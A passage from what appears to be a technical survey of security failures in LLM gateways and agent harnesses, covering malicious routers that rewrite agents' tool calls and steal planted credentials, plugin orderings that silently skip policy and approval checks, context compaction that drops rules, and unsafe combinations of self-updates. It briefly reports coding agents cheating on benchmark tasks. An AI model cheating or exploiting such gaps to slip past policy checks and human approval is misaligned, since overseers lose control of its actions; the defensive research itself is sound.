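The researchers also sent their own credentials through the routers, including keys to Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and to an Ethereum wallet, and watched for anyone using them.

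| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| Hid such changes until certain conditions were met | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money from a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two evasive routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only in Rust or Go projects, and only when the agent was running commands without asking the user's permission. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests didn't activate, and the tests would not have detected a router that only stored a credential. The counts are therefore minimums for this sample. They are a poor guide to gateways in general, because most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excluded enterprise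 services. One case among 28 paid routers is also too little evidence to show whether paying makes a user safer.

These nine routers failed individually, not through composition. A router that replaces a command with an attacker's fails at its own task of passing the command on, and the remedy is to stop using it. The LiteLLM faults occurred with honest operators and can be reproduced by anyone who recreates the conditions, whereas a malicious router may behave correctly while it is being tested.

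An honest operator can unknowingly run malicious software. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites the malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which appeared on Python's public package index in March 2026 and stole credentials. An honest operator can also forward requests to a dishonest one. For example, a reseller may buy from an aggregator that buys from another gateway, while the customer knows only the reseller.

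Liu and colleagues tested how easily traffic strays along such chains by setting up poorly secured routers as decoys. Other people's traffic soon flowed through the decoys, which handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for permission, so a hostile operator could have changed a command and had it executed.

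The researchers then tested defences that users can install without the provider's help. The strongest blocked commands that downloaded from unapproved sites or installed unapproved packages. It stopped every attack in the main test and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but attackers who knew about it and placed their code on an approved site got past it every time. Liu and colleagues would prefer providers to sign each tool call so that the user's software could detect any change. No major provider did this at the time of the study. Legitimate changes would also fail the signature check. For example, if the company's guardrail masked an address in a tool call, the signature would no longer match.

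### A signed account of the route

Wang and Tian propose a gateway that lets the caller set the permitted route in advance and check afterwards which one it took. The part of the gateway that reads requests and calls providers runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't inspect or alter. Before sending anything, the client uses remote attestation, a cryptographic check of which program is running there. The rest of the gateway handles accounts and quotas, and forwards encrypted messages that it can't read.

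With each request, the client supplies a contract

*C* = (*R*₀, *R*, *F*, *k*, *h*).

*R* is the set of permitted routes, each with a provider, model, account and network address, and *R*₀ contains the routes allowed for the first attempt. *F* lists the permitted fallbacks and the kinds of failure that allow each one. *k* is the maximum number of attempts, and *h* is a fingerprint of the agreed price list. The operator has a policy in the same form, and the program allows only what both documents permit.

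In one of Wang and Tian's examples, a request must go to route A first and may go to route B only after a temporary failure such as a timeout.

| What happened | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accept | A may come first |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accept | A timeout permits the fallback |
| B succeeded without an attempt at A | Reject | B may not come first |
| A failed permanently, then B succeeded | Reject | This failure does not permit the fallback |
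| A timed out, then B's model succeeded at another address | Reject | The address is not permitted |

A simple list of approved routes would have accepted the third and fourth cases, since they use only A and B.

When the reply is complete, the program signs a record that lists every attempt, the usage, the charge and a fingerprint of the text. The client compares this record with the contract and with the reply it received. The client can display text as it arrives, but should wait for a valid record before doing anything irreversible. In one test, Wang and Tian removed the failed first attempt from a record, and the client rejected the result.

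The checks added little latency, 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile when requests ran one at a time, but peak throughput fell to 79% of an ordinary gateway's. The evidence from real use is limited to 30 live requests that the prototype completed. Each had only one permitted route, so fallbacks ran only against simulated providers.

A valid record proves which provider the gateway called and which model it requested, but not that the provider ran that model. The operator can also withhold the record, in which case the client can detect only that confirmation is missing.

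The design would help with some of LiteLLM's faults more than others. It forbids the mid-stream fallback in issue 18229, and it builds every attempt from the same saved request, so one converter can't spoil the next one's input. But if the second provider's converter itself drops images, the record will still be valid. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't establish that it is correct, and Wang and Tian explicitly allow conversions in which two different requests produce the same provider call. The guarantee doesn't cover races in quota counters, because quotas belong to the part of the gateway that the environment doesn't protect.

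The contract has no field for guardrails either, so a valid record could describe a permitted route even if Ana's address was sent unmasked. Encryption makes this harder to fix because a guardrail in the ordinary part of the gateway can no longer read the text. The company would have to run the guardrail in the client or inside the protected program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a stricter protected router that certifies it passed every byte on unchanged. This suits a caller who fears tampering, but the router could not do the masking itself, because masking changes the text.

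Ana's company could still use a contract to enforce its rule about customer records. The contract would list the company's own model as the only route and permit no fallback. If that model crashed, the employee would get an error, and the address would stay inside the company.

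## Agent plugins: policy checks lost after routine configuration changes

An agent harness is the software around a model that runs its tools, keeps its state and applies policy and approval checks. Unlike a gateway, it carries out what the model proposes. If a coding agent proposes to edit a file, the harness determines whether the edit happens. Developers often assemble the checks from plugins by different authors, and operators may reconfigure them while the harness is in use, for example by switching a plugin to another mode, saving a permission or moving a log.

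DeepSeek Harness, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, uses this approach extensively. DeepSeek says that "everything is a plugin", including the models, tools, storage and user interface, and developers can swap any of them through configuration without changing the source code.

*When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety checks survive routine configuration changes. The study covered five harnesses (DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Pi and Deep Agents) and a main sample of fourteen independently written plugins, eleven for DeepSeek Harness and three for OpenCode. In several tests, a prohibited edit went through even though all the plugins involved were active. Nobody had changed any code in these cases, unlike those in which component updates are safe alone but unsafe together.

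### Joining the records of a single edit

Suppose developers at Ana's company use a coding agent to maintain the program that drafts invoice reminders. The company's policy forbids the agent from editing the file that holds the masking settings, and a developer also has to approve each edit. If the file is unchanged at the end of the day, that doesn't show whether the policy check works. The check may have blocked an edit, a developer may have rejected one first, or the model may never have proposed one.

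Xia and colleagues therefore joined the records of each action's proposed tool call, policy service decision, operator reply and effect on the file. They matched calls to policy decisions by session, tool and arguments. They concluded that an edit had bypassed the policy check if it was approved and changed the file but had no matching policy decision. They drew this conclusion only where they had the policy service's full record for that path, because a missing entry could also mean that the log was incomplete. Otherwise they labelled the requirement "unsupported", meaning that the evidence didn't show whether it had been met. They also had the policy plugin block a read in the same process, which showed that the plugin was still running.

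Most tests used programmed replies in place of the model so the researchers could repeat the same sequence of edits. In seven comparisons, live models chose their own actions. The operator's replies were always programmed, so the study doesn't show how often a real developer would approve a prohibited edit.

The researchers chose cases that would expose different ways of combining checks. Their results show that the failures occur in particular released versions, but not how often they occur in practice. The DeepSeek releases were also developer previews, and DeepSeek expects their core plugins and interfaces to keep changing.

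### A mode change that moved the policy check

The main test combined two DeepSeek Harness plugins. Governance submits tool calls to a policy service, and Tool Approval prompts the operator to approve them. Each plugin registers a callback, a function that the harness calls before running a tool. The callbacks form a chain, and each can either return a decision or pass the call to the next. Tool Approval returned a decision on edit calls without passing them on, so a policy check later in the chain never ran.

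By default, the harness calls plugins in the order they registered. Xia and colleagues put the policy plugin first and ran it in observe mode, which operators use to calibrate a policy. They tried one edit, and the policy evaluated it. They then made the documented change to enforce mode. To apply the new setting, the harness discarded the running copy of the policy plugin and created another, which registered last, after the approval plugin. The policy evaluated none of the next five edits. The policy's rules prohibited one of them, but that edit executed once the operator had approved it.

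Turning the approval plugin off and on again moved it to the end of the chain, and the policy then evaluated all five edits. After the next mode change, it again evaluated none. The processes that lost the check had the same plugins and final settings as those that kept it, so comparing configuration files would not have revealed the difference.

No status check revealed the problem. Both plugins were active, and the plugin manager gave no warning. The policy plugin still blocked prohibited reads, because the approval plugin was set to handle only edits. An administrator who tested the policy by asking the agent to open a forbidden file would have concluded that the policy was working.

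The researchers had to arrange the policy-first order themselves. In all 24 starts where they recorded the order for the unmodified pair, the approval plugin registered first, although the configuration listed the policy plugin first. The harness's base profile does state that "Row order carries no load semantics". Judging from the code, each plugin registers as soon as it finishes loading, so the order may depend on how its developer packaged it. The policy also missed edits in all 32 starts that the researchers ran without their own code in the harness. An operator using this pair could therefore lose the check without changing the mode.

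Live models produced the same pattern. Five models made 28 reads and 28 edits with the approval plugin in place, and the policy evaluated all of the reads but none of the edits. In a longer task, models added a feature to another plugin, and their work had to pass all 390 of that plugin's existing tests. One model passed both with the approval plugin and with an alternative that kept the policy check, and the quality of its finished work did not indicate which one was in use. After the mode change, the policy decided all 44 of the model's edits and shell commands with the alternative, but none of the 19 with the approval plugin.

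The same fault occurred with plugins other than Governance and Tool Approval. When the researchers replaced Governance with another policy plugin, Intutic, a configuration change put Intutic behind the approval plugin, and the prohibited edit executed in all six processes. Another approval plugin, Edit Approval, also caused the policy check to be lost on an earlier release of the harness.

### Preventing, deciding and evaluating

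A company that wants its policy "enforced" may mean any of three things, which Xia and colleagues judged separately. The five edits after the mode change show how they differ. The policy would have blocked one edit, allowed two and referred two to the operator. The operator approved the edit the policy would have blocked, one of the two it would have allowed and one of the two it would have referred, and rejected the other two.

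| Requirement | Edits that broke it |
|---|---|
| No prohibited edit takes effect | 1 of 5 |
| The policy decides before any edit executes, and its prohibitions hold | 3 of 5 |
| The policy evaluates every proposed edit, including those that someone else rejects | 5 of 5 |

Each requirement includes the one above it. The first would be enough to protect the masking settings. The second is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation. The third, which Xia and colleagues chose themselves, matters to an operator calibrating a policy. If the policy evaluates only edits developers have already approved, the operator can't compare its decisions with the developers' decisions on the edits they rejected.

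One of the researchers' own modifications put the policy check after the plugin chain, at the point where the harness runs the tool. In the test, the check stopped every prohibited edit and evaluated every edit that executed. It evaluated only four of the six proposed edits, because the approval plugin had already rejected the other two. Whether the modification succeeds depends on whether the company requires the check to evaluate every proposed edit or only every edit that executes.

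### Repairs that held and repairs that moved the fault

Several arrangements kept the policy in the path both at a fresh start and after the mode change. Others did so in only one of these cases. Half of the starts below used one edit and half used five.

| Arrangement | Edits evaluated at a start | Edits evaluated after the mode change |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Harness asks for approval after the whole chain | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
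| Policy plugin always registers at the front | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Approval plugin passes the call on (AgentGuard) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Policy plugin changes mode without restarting | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Policy plugin repackaged as a single module | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |

If the only known failure follows a mode change, the obvious repair is to change the mode without restarting the policy plugin. This preserves the existing order, including the wrong order left by an ordinary start. Repackaging the plugin makes it load sooner and register first, but it still goes to the back when the harness recreates it. A developer who tested only the reported failure could have released either repair in good faith.

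The arrangements that preserved the policy check also have conditions. Using the harness's own approval question requires a read-only mode that is not the default, and in that mode live models had to obtain wider permission for edits that the policy allowed. It also works only if no other plugin ends the chain before the policy check. Registering the policy check at the front of the chain is simple until a second plugin also registers there, a case the researchers did not test. AgentGuard, a published approval plugin, passes approved calls on to the policy, so the order of the two didn't affect the tested edits. According to its code, however, if AgentGuard denies an edit, the chain ends and the policy does not evaluate that edit.

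In another version, the approval plugin waits until the policy plugin has registered. This worked at startup, after the mode change, and after someone reapplied the approval plugin. But it relies on a private field in the harness's code, which a later release could change without notice.

### A permission that also switched off the review

OpenCode, a coding agent with its own permission system, kept its checks in the same order. When its rules call for approval, the user can allow an action once or always. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, "always" saves a lasting rule for the whole project. Earlier OpenCode documentation limited that choice to the current session, so the same answer now lasts much longer.

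Permission Reviewer, an independently written plugin, applies a policy to requests that still need the operator's approval. With no saved rule, the plugin evaluated all five test edits, both at startup and after a reload. In four processes, the operator then answered "always" to one request, which saved a rule allowing edits to any file. The policy prohibited the next edit, but OpenCode treated it as already allowed, so the plugin skipped it and the edit took effect. In two comparison processes, the operator answered "once", and the plugin evaluated every later edit. Revoking the saved rule restored the policy check.

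Permission Reviewer worked as documented. Relying on it as the final authority was a mistake because its scope shrinks each time a user saves a permission. A developer at Ana's company who chooses "always" probably means "stop asking me", but that choice also stops the plugin from checking the edits against the company's policy.

Xia and colleagues compared several remedies. In one, they widened the plugin's scope to include requests that a saved rule already allows. The plugin then evaluated all six later edits in each of two processes. It missed an edit that OpenCode's own configuration denied, because OpenCode rejects such an edit before it reaches the plugin, but this breaks only the strictest of the three requirements. The modified plugin also resumed asking the operator about edits that the policy allowed, so saving a permission no longer prevented those prompts.

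Checking immediately before the tool runs also covered the denied edit, but the researchers' version could not prompt the operator at that point, so it blocked any edit that the policy referred to a person. A published plugin called ACP also covered every edit, but under the saved rule it let a referred edit run without prompting the operator again. After the researchers changed how ACP handled referrals, it prompted the operator again, and the operator's answer took effect. All three checks evaluated the same kinds of edit, so counting evaluations would not distinguish them.

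The company would not need a plugin for a fixed prohibition. In OpenCode, a saved approval never overrides a "deny" rule in the configuration, and administrators can add separate policies that apply after saved approvals. A deny rule for the masking file would protect it from the edit, write and patch tools. Shell commands have their own rules, so the company would have to cover them separately. A fixed rule also cannot query a policy service about the circumstances of an edit. Xia and colleagues say only that a comparable deny rule in Claude Code prevents the effect. Hookify, a plugin that runs local rules in Claude Code, still evaluated commands after the user had saved a permission, and it blocked a destructive one.

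### Source labels that disappeared with the plugin

A policy check can run on every edit and still lack a fact it needs. Airlock, a plugin for DeepSeek Harness, labels each piece of text in a conversation by how much its source can be trusted. Xia and colleagues added a rule that denies edits while any relevant text comes from an untrusted source, such as a web page that might contain hidden instructions.

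They then changed only where Airlock writes its log. The harness recreated the plugin to apply the change, and the new copy had none of the old labels, so it treated the earlier text as the user's own. The edit that the rule should have stopped went ahead. Under Airlock's built-in rules, the same kind of change allowed a shell command that the plugin had previously blocked, although the untrusted note was still in the text sent to the model.

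RiskProof, another plugin that tracks sources, lost its labels when the researchers switched it from observe to enforce mode. This loss is predicted in a comment in the plugin's code. The researchers themselves set the requirement that labels carry over between modes, so this case is weaker evidence of a defect than Airlock's.

Labels also have to survive compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary and keeps the recent part word for word. According to Airlock's documentation, compaction cannot remove a label. This was true for text that went into the summary, because the summary inherited the label, but untrusted text in the recent part lost its label. The harness had renamed the fields that identify the replaced part of the conversation, and Airlock still used the old names, much as LiteLLM's helpers did not recognise the newer item types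 in OpenAI's Responses format.

| Version of Airlock or substitute | Plugin recreated | Conversation compacted | Compacted, then recreated | Harmless edits still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Failed | Held for summarised text, failed for recent text | Not tested | Yes |
| Settings change without a restart | Held | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Reads the new field names | Not tested | Held | Failed | Yes |
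| Rebuilds labels from the conversation history | Not tested | Held | Held | Yes |
| Saves labels in a journal | Not tested | Held | Held | Yes |
| Keeps no labels and refuses summaries of unknown origin | Not tested | Held | Held | No |

Reading the new field names fixed the compaction fault, but the labels were still stored inside the plugin and were lost the next time the harness recreated it. The versions that survived both compaction and recreation either stored the labels elsewhere or could rebuild them. Rebuilding is possible because DeepSeek Harness records everything the model sees in an append-only log. The version that rebuilt the labels failed 41 of Airlock's 390 tests because the tests used a simplified stand-in for the harness that had no access to this log.

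The version with no labels blocked all eight edits that the rule forbade, but it also refused all four harmless ones because it had no way to determine which summaries came from trusted text. Refusing whatever is uncertain is safe but may make the agent useless after its first compaction. The CONTINUITY proposal would instead require components to pass information about the source of text to one another.

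Losing state does not always weaken a check. Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, developed a formal model of harnesses whose components change during use. It describes a harness by its active modules and its current state. Loading a module gives it fresh starting values, whatever it held before. One of Ji's examples is a DeepSeek Harness plugin that lets an agent write to a file only if the agent has read the current version. If *M* is the plugin and *seen* means that the agent has read the file, unloading and reloading the plugin produces

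({*M*}, *seen*) → (∅, nothing recorded) → ({*M*}, not *seen*).

When Ji tested this, the harness refused the next write until the agent had read the file again. The reload erased the plugin's memory, as it did with Airlock. With no record, Ji's plugin assumes that the agent hasn't read the file, whereas Airlock assumed that the text came from the user. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission favours Ji's design. However, that design doesn't help while the plugin is unloaded. In that state, the harness accepted a write to a file that had changed since the agent last read it. Ji's model correctly predicted the outcome of all 39 operations attempted in four such sequences.

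Plugins can also fail by keeping old state for too long. Ensemble, an OpenCode plugin, gives several agents a shared board for notes. According to its documentation, its lookup returns only members that have not shut down. In the tests, a member that had shut down still received a new item, apparently because the running plugin used a stored list that never expires. After a restart, the plugin checked the saved status and refused the delivery. Here, recreating the plugin restored the intended behaviour if members are supposed to rejoin explicitly. If resuming a member's work counts as rejoining, the delivery was correct and the refusal was the fault.

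### Instructions that a summary leaves out

Compaction can also remove a rule that exists only in the conversation. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a long task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73 of the three rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51.

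The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries preserved 81% of these instructions. They left out 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, probably because a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the work. An instruction like "Don't touch the masking settings" doesn't help with that, and the agent can't recover it from the files as it could a half-finished feature.

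*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a far lower survival rate of 17% from a suite of tests. Salle and colleagues mention an earlier study with the same figure, which used mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows and simulated the compaction. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the model and setting. In the test suite, extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them preserved most of them.

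A lost instruction does not necessarily lead to a breach. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started. Still, a company with a plugin that enforces its policy should not keep that policy only in the prompt. The plugin's labels can be lost in a similar way, and storing them explicitly helps. *Securing and Auditing* found that when systems condensed their stored memories, they often kept a claim but dropped the restrictions on its use. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

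### Approving calls together or one at a time

A person's decision about a tool call can be lost or misapplied before the call runs. Deep Agents, a harness from the software company LangChain, can ask for approval in two ways. In batched review, it pauses once after the model's turn and presents all the tool calls that need a decision. In per-call review, it pauses each call just before the tool runs.

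When someone rejects a tool call in batched review, the harness records the rejection as a message. A router, which decides what the agent does next, then keeps the call from reaching the part of the harness that runs tools. But other added code can bypass the router and send calls there. A user reported this behaviour in September 2026.

Xia and colleagues ran eighteen workflows, covering both kinds of review, three routes and three operator responses (approval, rejection and no answer). Both kinds of review worked on the normal route. Batched review failed in four of its six workflows on direct routes. In three of these, the code skipped ahead before the review, so the tool ran before the operator was asked. In the fourth, the code skipped ahead after the review, and a call ran although the operator had rejected it. The code also skipped ahead after the review in the two workflows that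 held, but the operator had approved the call or had not yet answered. Per-call review held in all nine of its workflows, including six on direct routes, because it applies the decision where the tool runs.

LangChain's *human in the loop* recommends per-call review for new agents, and LangChain plans to make it the default in its next major release. Per-call review still depends on the order of components. If a developer lists the code that retries failed tools ahead of the review, the person has to review the call again on each retry. LangChain also lets developers write a condition that determines which calls need approval, and the harness evaluates it again when work resumes. If the condition has become false by then, the tool runs even if the person rejected the call. A condition that depends on something that may change, such as the time of day, would therefore be a poor choice.

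Pausing for an answer can also make an agent repeat work. When a paused step resumes, LangChain reruns it from the beginning, including anything it did before the pause. The researchers put a completed edit and a pending one into the same step, which LangChain's documentation warns against. The agent repeated the first edit after either answer, and after an approval the duplicate stopped the program from compiling. With one step per tool call, the harness had saved the first edit's result and didn't repeat the edit.

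### Five questions about an arrangement of checks

Xia and colleagues condense their cases into five overlapping questions that a designer can ask about a proposed arrangement. They use "carrier" to mean the order of components or the stored information that a check depends on.

| Question | What the designer asks | Loss in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Does the required decision come before the action on every route? | The approval plugin ended the chain before the policy check |
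| Eligibility | Does the check handle a request in every state that the rule covers? | Permission Reviewer skipped edits that a saved rule allowed |
| Lifetime | Does the stored information last as long as decisions need it, and stay current? | Recreating Airlock erased its labels |
| Interpretation | Do the components that write and read the information agree on its format and meaning? | Airlock looked for field names that the harness had changed |
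| Control | Who can change the carrier, and is it the component that relies on it? | The harness determined where the recreated policy plugin registered |

Reachability and eligibility both concern coverage, which requires every path to an effect to go through the check. Lifetime and interpretation mostly concern visibility, because Airlock examined the edit but no longer had the fact that made it dangerous. The fifth question differs from the condition that a verdict must control what the system executes. The rejected call that ran anyway broke that condition, but Xia and colleagues classify the case under reachability because the direct route skipped the router.

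The control question applies to most of the losses in DeepSeek Harness. The policy plugin needed to be first and Airlock needed its labels, but the harness set the plugin order and determined how long each copy of Airlock lasted. At Ana's company, the person who moves a log file may not be responsible for the policy and may have no reason to suspect that moving the file could affect it.

Harness developers could let plugins declare which of them must run first. They could also collect every plugin's verdict and block the action if any of them is a denial, as Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, does with one kind of check. This second approach would have to replace a chain that stops at the first answer, because such a chain can end before the policy check runs.

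Operators usually can't redesign the harness, but they can test it after each change. Xia and colleagues advise checking that an edit covered by the policy reaches the policy service after every start and every mode change. A test read would not have revealed the lost checks in DeepSeek Harness, because it would have passed throughout. Xia and colleagues made nearly all the changes in their own tests between tool calls, so their results provide little evidence about an edit already under way when someone changes the mode.

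## Component updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

The checks in DeepSeek Harness disappeared after someone changed a setting, but some agents also change their own components. After a task, such an agent may store a lesson in memory, rewrite part of its prompt, save a procedure as a reusable skill or build a new tool, and it keeps these changes for later tasks. A developer can test each update before accepting it, but updates accepted weeks apart end up in the same harness. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often updates that had each passed a test led to unsafe behaviour when combined.

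In their example, a rule lets everyone in an authorised group use the bank accounts that the agent knows about. One update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and another update, to the memory, adds an account called BoA. Bob can use BoA only after both updates, because he must be in the group and the agent must know about the account. Together, the updates give him access that nobody decided to allow.

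The rule works as written, and some companies would want every authorised person to have access to every new account. The result is a failure only if it breaks a limit that is not stated in either update, so someone testing either update has no particular reason to look for it.

### Four runs for each pair

Zhang and colleagues combined updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools in one harness running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. They generated each type of update with a different existing method. No attacker was involved, and none of the updates was written to cause harm.

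For each request and each pair of updates to different components, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both, keeping everything else the same. A pair counted only if the agent was safe in the first three runs and could still do the requested task with either update alone. They recorded a composition failure if the agent broke a safety rule in the fourth run and the record of its actions showed that the harmful behaviour needed both updates.

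The run with neither update shows whether the model would have behaved the same way without the combination. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave six models a harmful request along with two skills that looked dangerous in combination. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with the two skills and in 17 of 18 with no skills installed, so the pair had not made them more compliant.

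Three updates give eight possible configurations, from none applied to all three. Zhang and colleagues counted a three-way failure only if the agent was safe and useful in the seven configurations missing at least one update.

| Benchmark | Updates combined | Combinations tested | Safe and useful in every smaller configuration | Unsafe together | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
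| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |
| AgentDojo | 3 | 540 | 138 | 15 | 10.87% |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 681 | 578 | 3 | 0.52% |

In each of the 18 three-way failures, the agent had behaved safely with any two of the three updates, so testing every pair would not have revealed the problem. Agent-SafetyBench yielded only nine eligible triples, too few to analyse.

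### Why the rates don't carry over

Of the 1,411 pairs in total, 43 failed, or about 3%. But 88% of the pairs come from Agent Security Bench, so the combined rate mostly reflects how many pairs the researchers happened to build there.

On AgentDojo, the researchers used 60 variants of one request, to calculate a refund. They paired one tool update with each of ten other updates, one to memory and nine to prompts, so the 600 tests covered only ten different pairs. One problematic prompt update could have caused several of the 22 failures. Agent-SafetyBench had only 11 pairs, so one failure more or less would change the failure rate by nine percentage points. Even if those pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

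Agent Security Bench covered 47 ordinary tasks in ten fields, including finance and medicine. For this benchmark, the researchers had already discarded sets of updates that individually caused problems on the task they came from. That probably helps explain why 91% of the pairs were eligible, compared with 26% on AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to estimate how common these failures are in deployed systems.

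Chance can also produce an apparent composition failure. Suppose a new tool makes an agent misbehave in 2% of runs, and a new prompt has no effect. The tool will usually pass its one run alone, and the run with both updates will then fail 2% of the time, which is more than the rate on Agent Security Bench. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by inspecting what the agent did, but they report no repeated runs, which would have been a more direct test.

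Agents vary enough from run to run for this to matter. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each of their agent configurations five times on scientific tasks. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others, and they concluded that a reliable comparison takes about five runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that success rates on a programming benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some of this variation remained at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable.

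The effect of an update also depends on the model. For *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), the developers of a health assistant called Kicker made the same deliberately risky edit to several models' instructions. On Qwen3-14B, runs with a violation rose from 21 of 140 to 55 of 140, while on GPT-5.6 Sol the edit caused at most one. Unsafe combinations also occur with models other than Qwen. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several models with skills that almost never led to harm when used alone. In one set of tests, the rate of harmful outcomes reached 33.6% when the agent could combine them.

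These percentages are of little use for estimating how often a gateway will fail. Bob's access to BoA depends partly on how a model behaves, whereas LiteLLM's missing guardrail was a fault in ordinary code that affected every request meeting certain conditions. How often such a fault occurs depends on the operator's settings and traffic.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

Suppose a harness has three types of component (memory, prompts or skills, and tools) and ten stored states of each, such as ten memories. There are three ways to choose two types, and each gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. Choosing one state of every type gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 triples. The total is

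3 × 100 + 1,000 = 1,300.

An eleventh memory forms 20 new pairs, one with each prompt and tool, and 100 new triples, so it adds 120 combinations. In general, with *d* types and *n* states of each, the number of combinations is

C(*d*, 2)*n*² + C(*d*, 3)*n*³ + … + C(*d*, *d*)*n*^*d*,

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* types from *d*. For three types, the total grows roughly with the cube of *n*.

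Testing 1,300 combinations on 60 requests each takes 78,000 runs, and running each test five times brings the total to 390,000. The 1,300 combinations don't include those within one component type, although other researchers have found pairs of memories that are harmful only together.

### Covering every pair with fewer tests

Combinatorial interaction testing is the established way to reduce this work. A tester describes the system as a list of parameters, each with a few possible values, then looks for a small set of tests in which every pair of values from different parameters occurs at least once. Such a set is called a covering array, and covering arrays can also be built for triples and larger combinations.

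The method saves work because one test covers many combinations at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a word processor with ten text styles that can each be on or off. The styles have 1,024 possible settings, but 13 tests cover every on-off combination of any three styles.

The saving is smaller for an agent with three component types. A test with one memory, one prompt and one tool covers three pairs, so covering all 300 pairs takes at least 100 tests. A tester can reach that minimum by numbering the states of each type from 0 to 9 and combining memory *i* and prompt *j* with the tool whose number is the last digit of *i* + *j*. Every pair then occurs exactly once. But each test contains only one triple, so covering all the triples takes 1,000 tests.

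Gateways suit the method better because they have many settings with few values each. LiteLLM's guardrails did not run on replies when an administrator had attached them to a model, they were set to run after the call, and the reply was not streamed. Tests of every pair of settings could miss this three-way combination, but tests of every triple would include it. Someone would still have to notice that the guardrail had not run. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem, because a test is of little use unless the tester can determine the correct result.

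*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which tests of all pairs could detect over 70% of faults and tests of all triples about 90%. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. These findings come from conventional software, but there is no evidence yet that failures in self-updating agents follow the same pattern.

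Covering arrays have other limitations. The 100 tests for the agent include only a tenth of the possible triples, so they would probably miss most three-way failures. They also test each pair of states alongside only one other state. If that other state is a tool that asks for confirmation before every payment, it may hide a problem that the pair would cause with any other tool. A tester also has to reduce each parameter to a short list of values, preferably no more than eight or ten, which is hard when the parameter is a prompt that could contain any text. Ordinary covering arrays ignore the order of events, which mattered for the agent plugins, and testing a combination once is not enough if the agent behaves differently from run to run.

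### A monitor for combinations in use

Zhang and colleagues propose checking combinations when the agent uses them. Their monitor keeps a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points. Each point is a version of a memory, prompt, skill or tool, and each link joins versions of different component types that might affect an action together.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, explains why an ordinary graph of capabilities is not enough. In such a graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is sufficient to obtain the second. Let cl(*A*) stand for everything an agent can reach if it starts with the capabilities in *A*. In Spera's smallest example,

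cl({*u*}) = {*u*}, cl({*v*}) = {*v*}, but cl({*u*, *v*}) = {*u*, *v*, *f*},

where *f* is forbidden. In Bob's case, *u* is membership of the group, *v* is the stored account and *f* is Bob's access to it. An arrow to *f* from either *u* or *v* would wrongly mean that one of them was sufficient, and without an arrow the graph would never reach *f*. A hypergraph can record that *f* needs both. Spera acknowledges that the basic idea is old in logic and computer security, and presents the proof as a precise version for modular AI agents.

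When an update arrives, the monitor adds the new state to the hypergraph. It searches the states and links within three steps of those related to the update and proposes new combinations modeled on earlier ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, discards proposals that seem implausible. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which states are active, for example because the agent has retrieved a memory or can use a tool. Once every state in a link is active for the same decision, a safety checker examines the proposed action and can block it. In Bob's case, the check would run when the new group list and the BoA record were both in use, before the agent opened the account.

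Zhang and colleagues compared the monitor with three other safeguards on the pairs from their first experiment. SHE retests the whole harness after an update, and HarnessLens retests selected behaviour.

| Safeguard | AgentDojo failures (157 pairs) | Agent-SafetyBench failures (11 pairs) | Agent Security Bench failures (1,243 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 |
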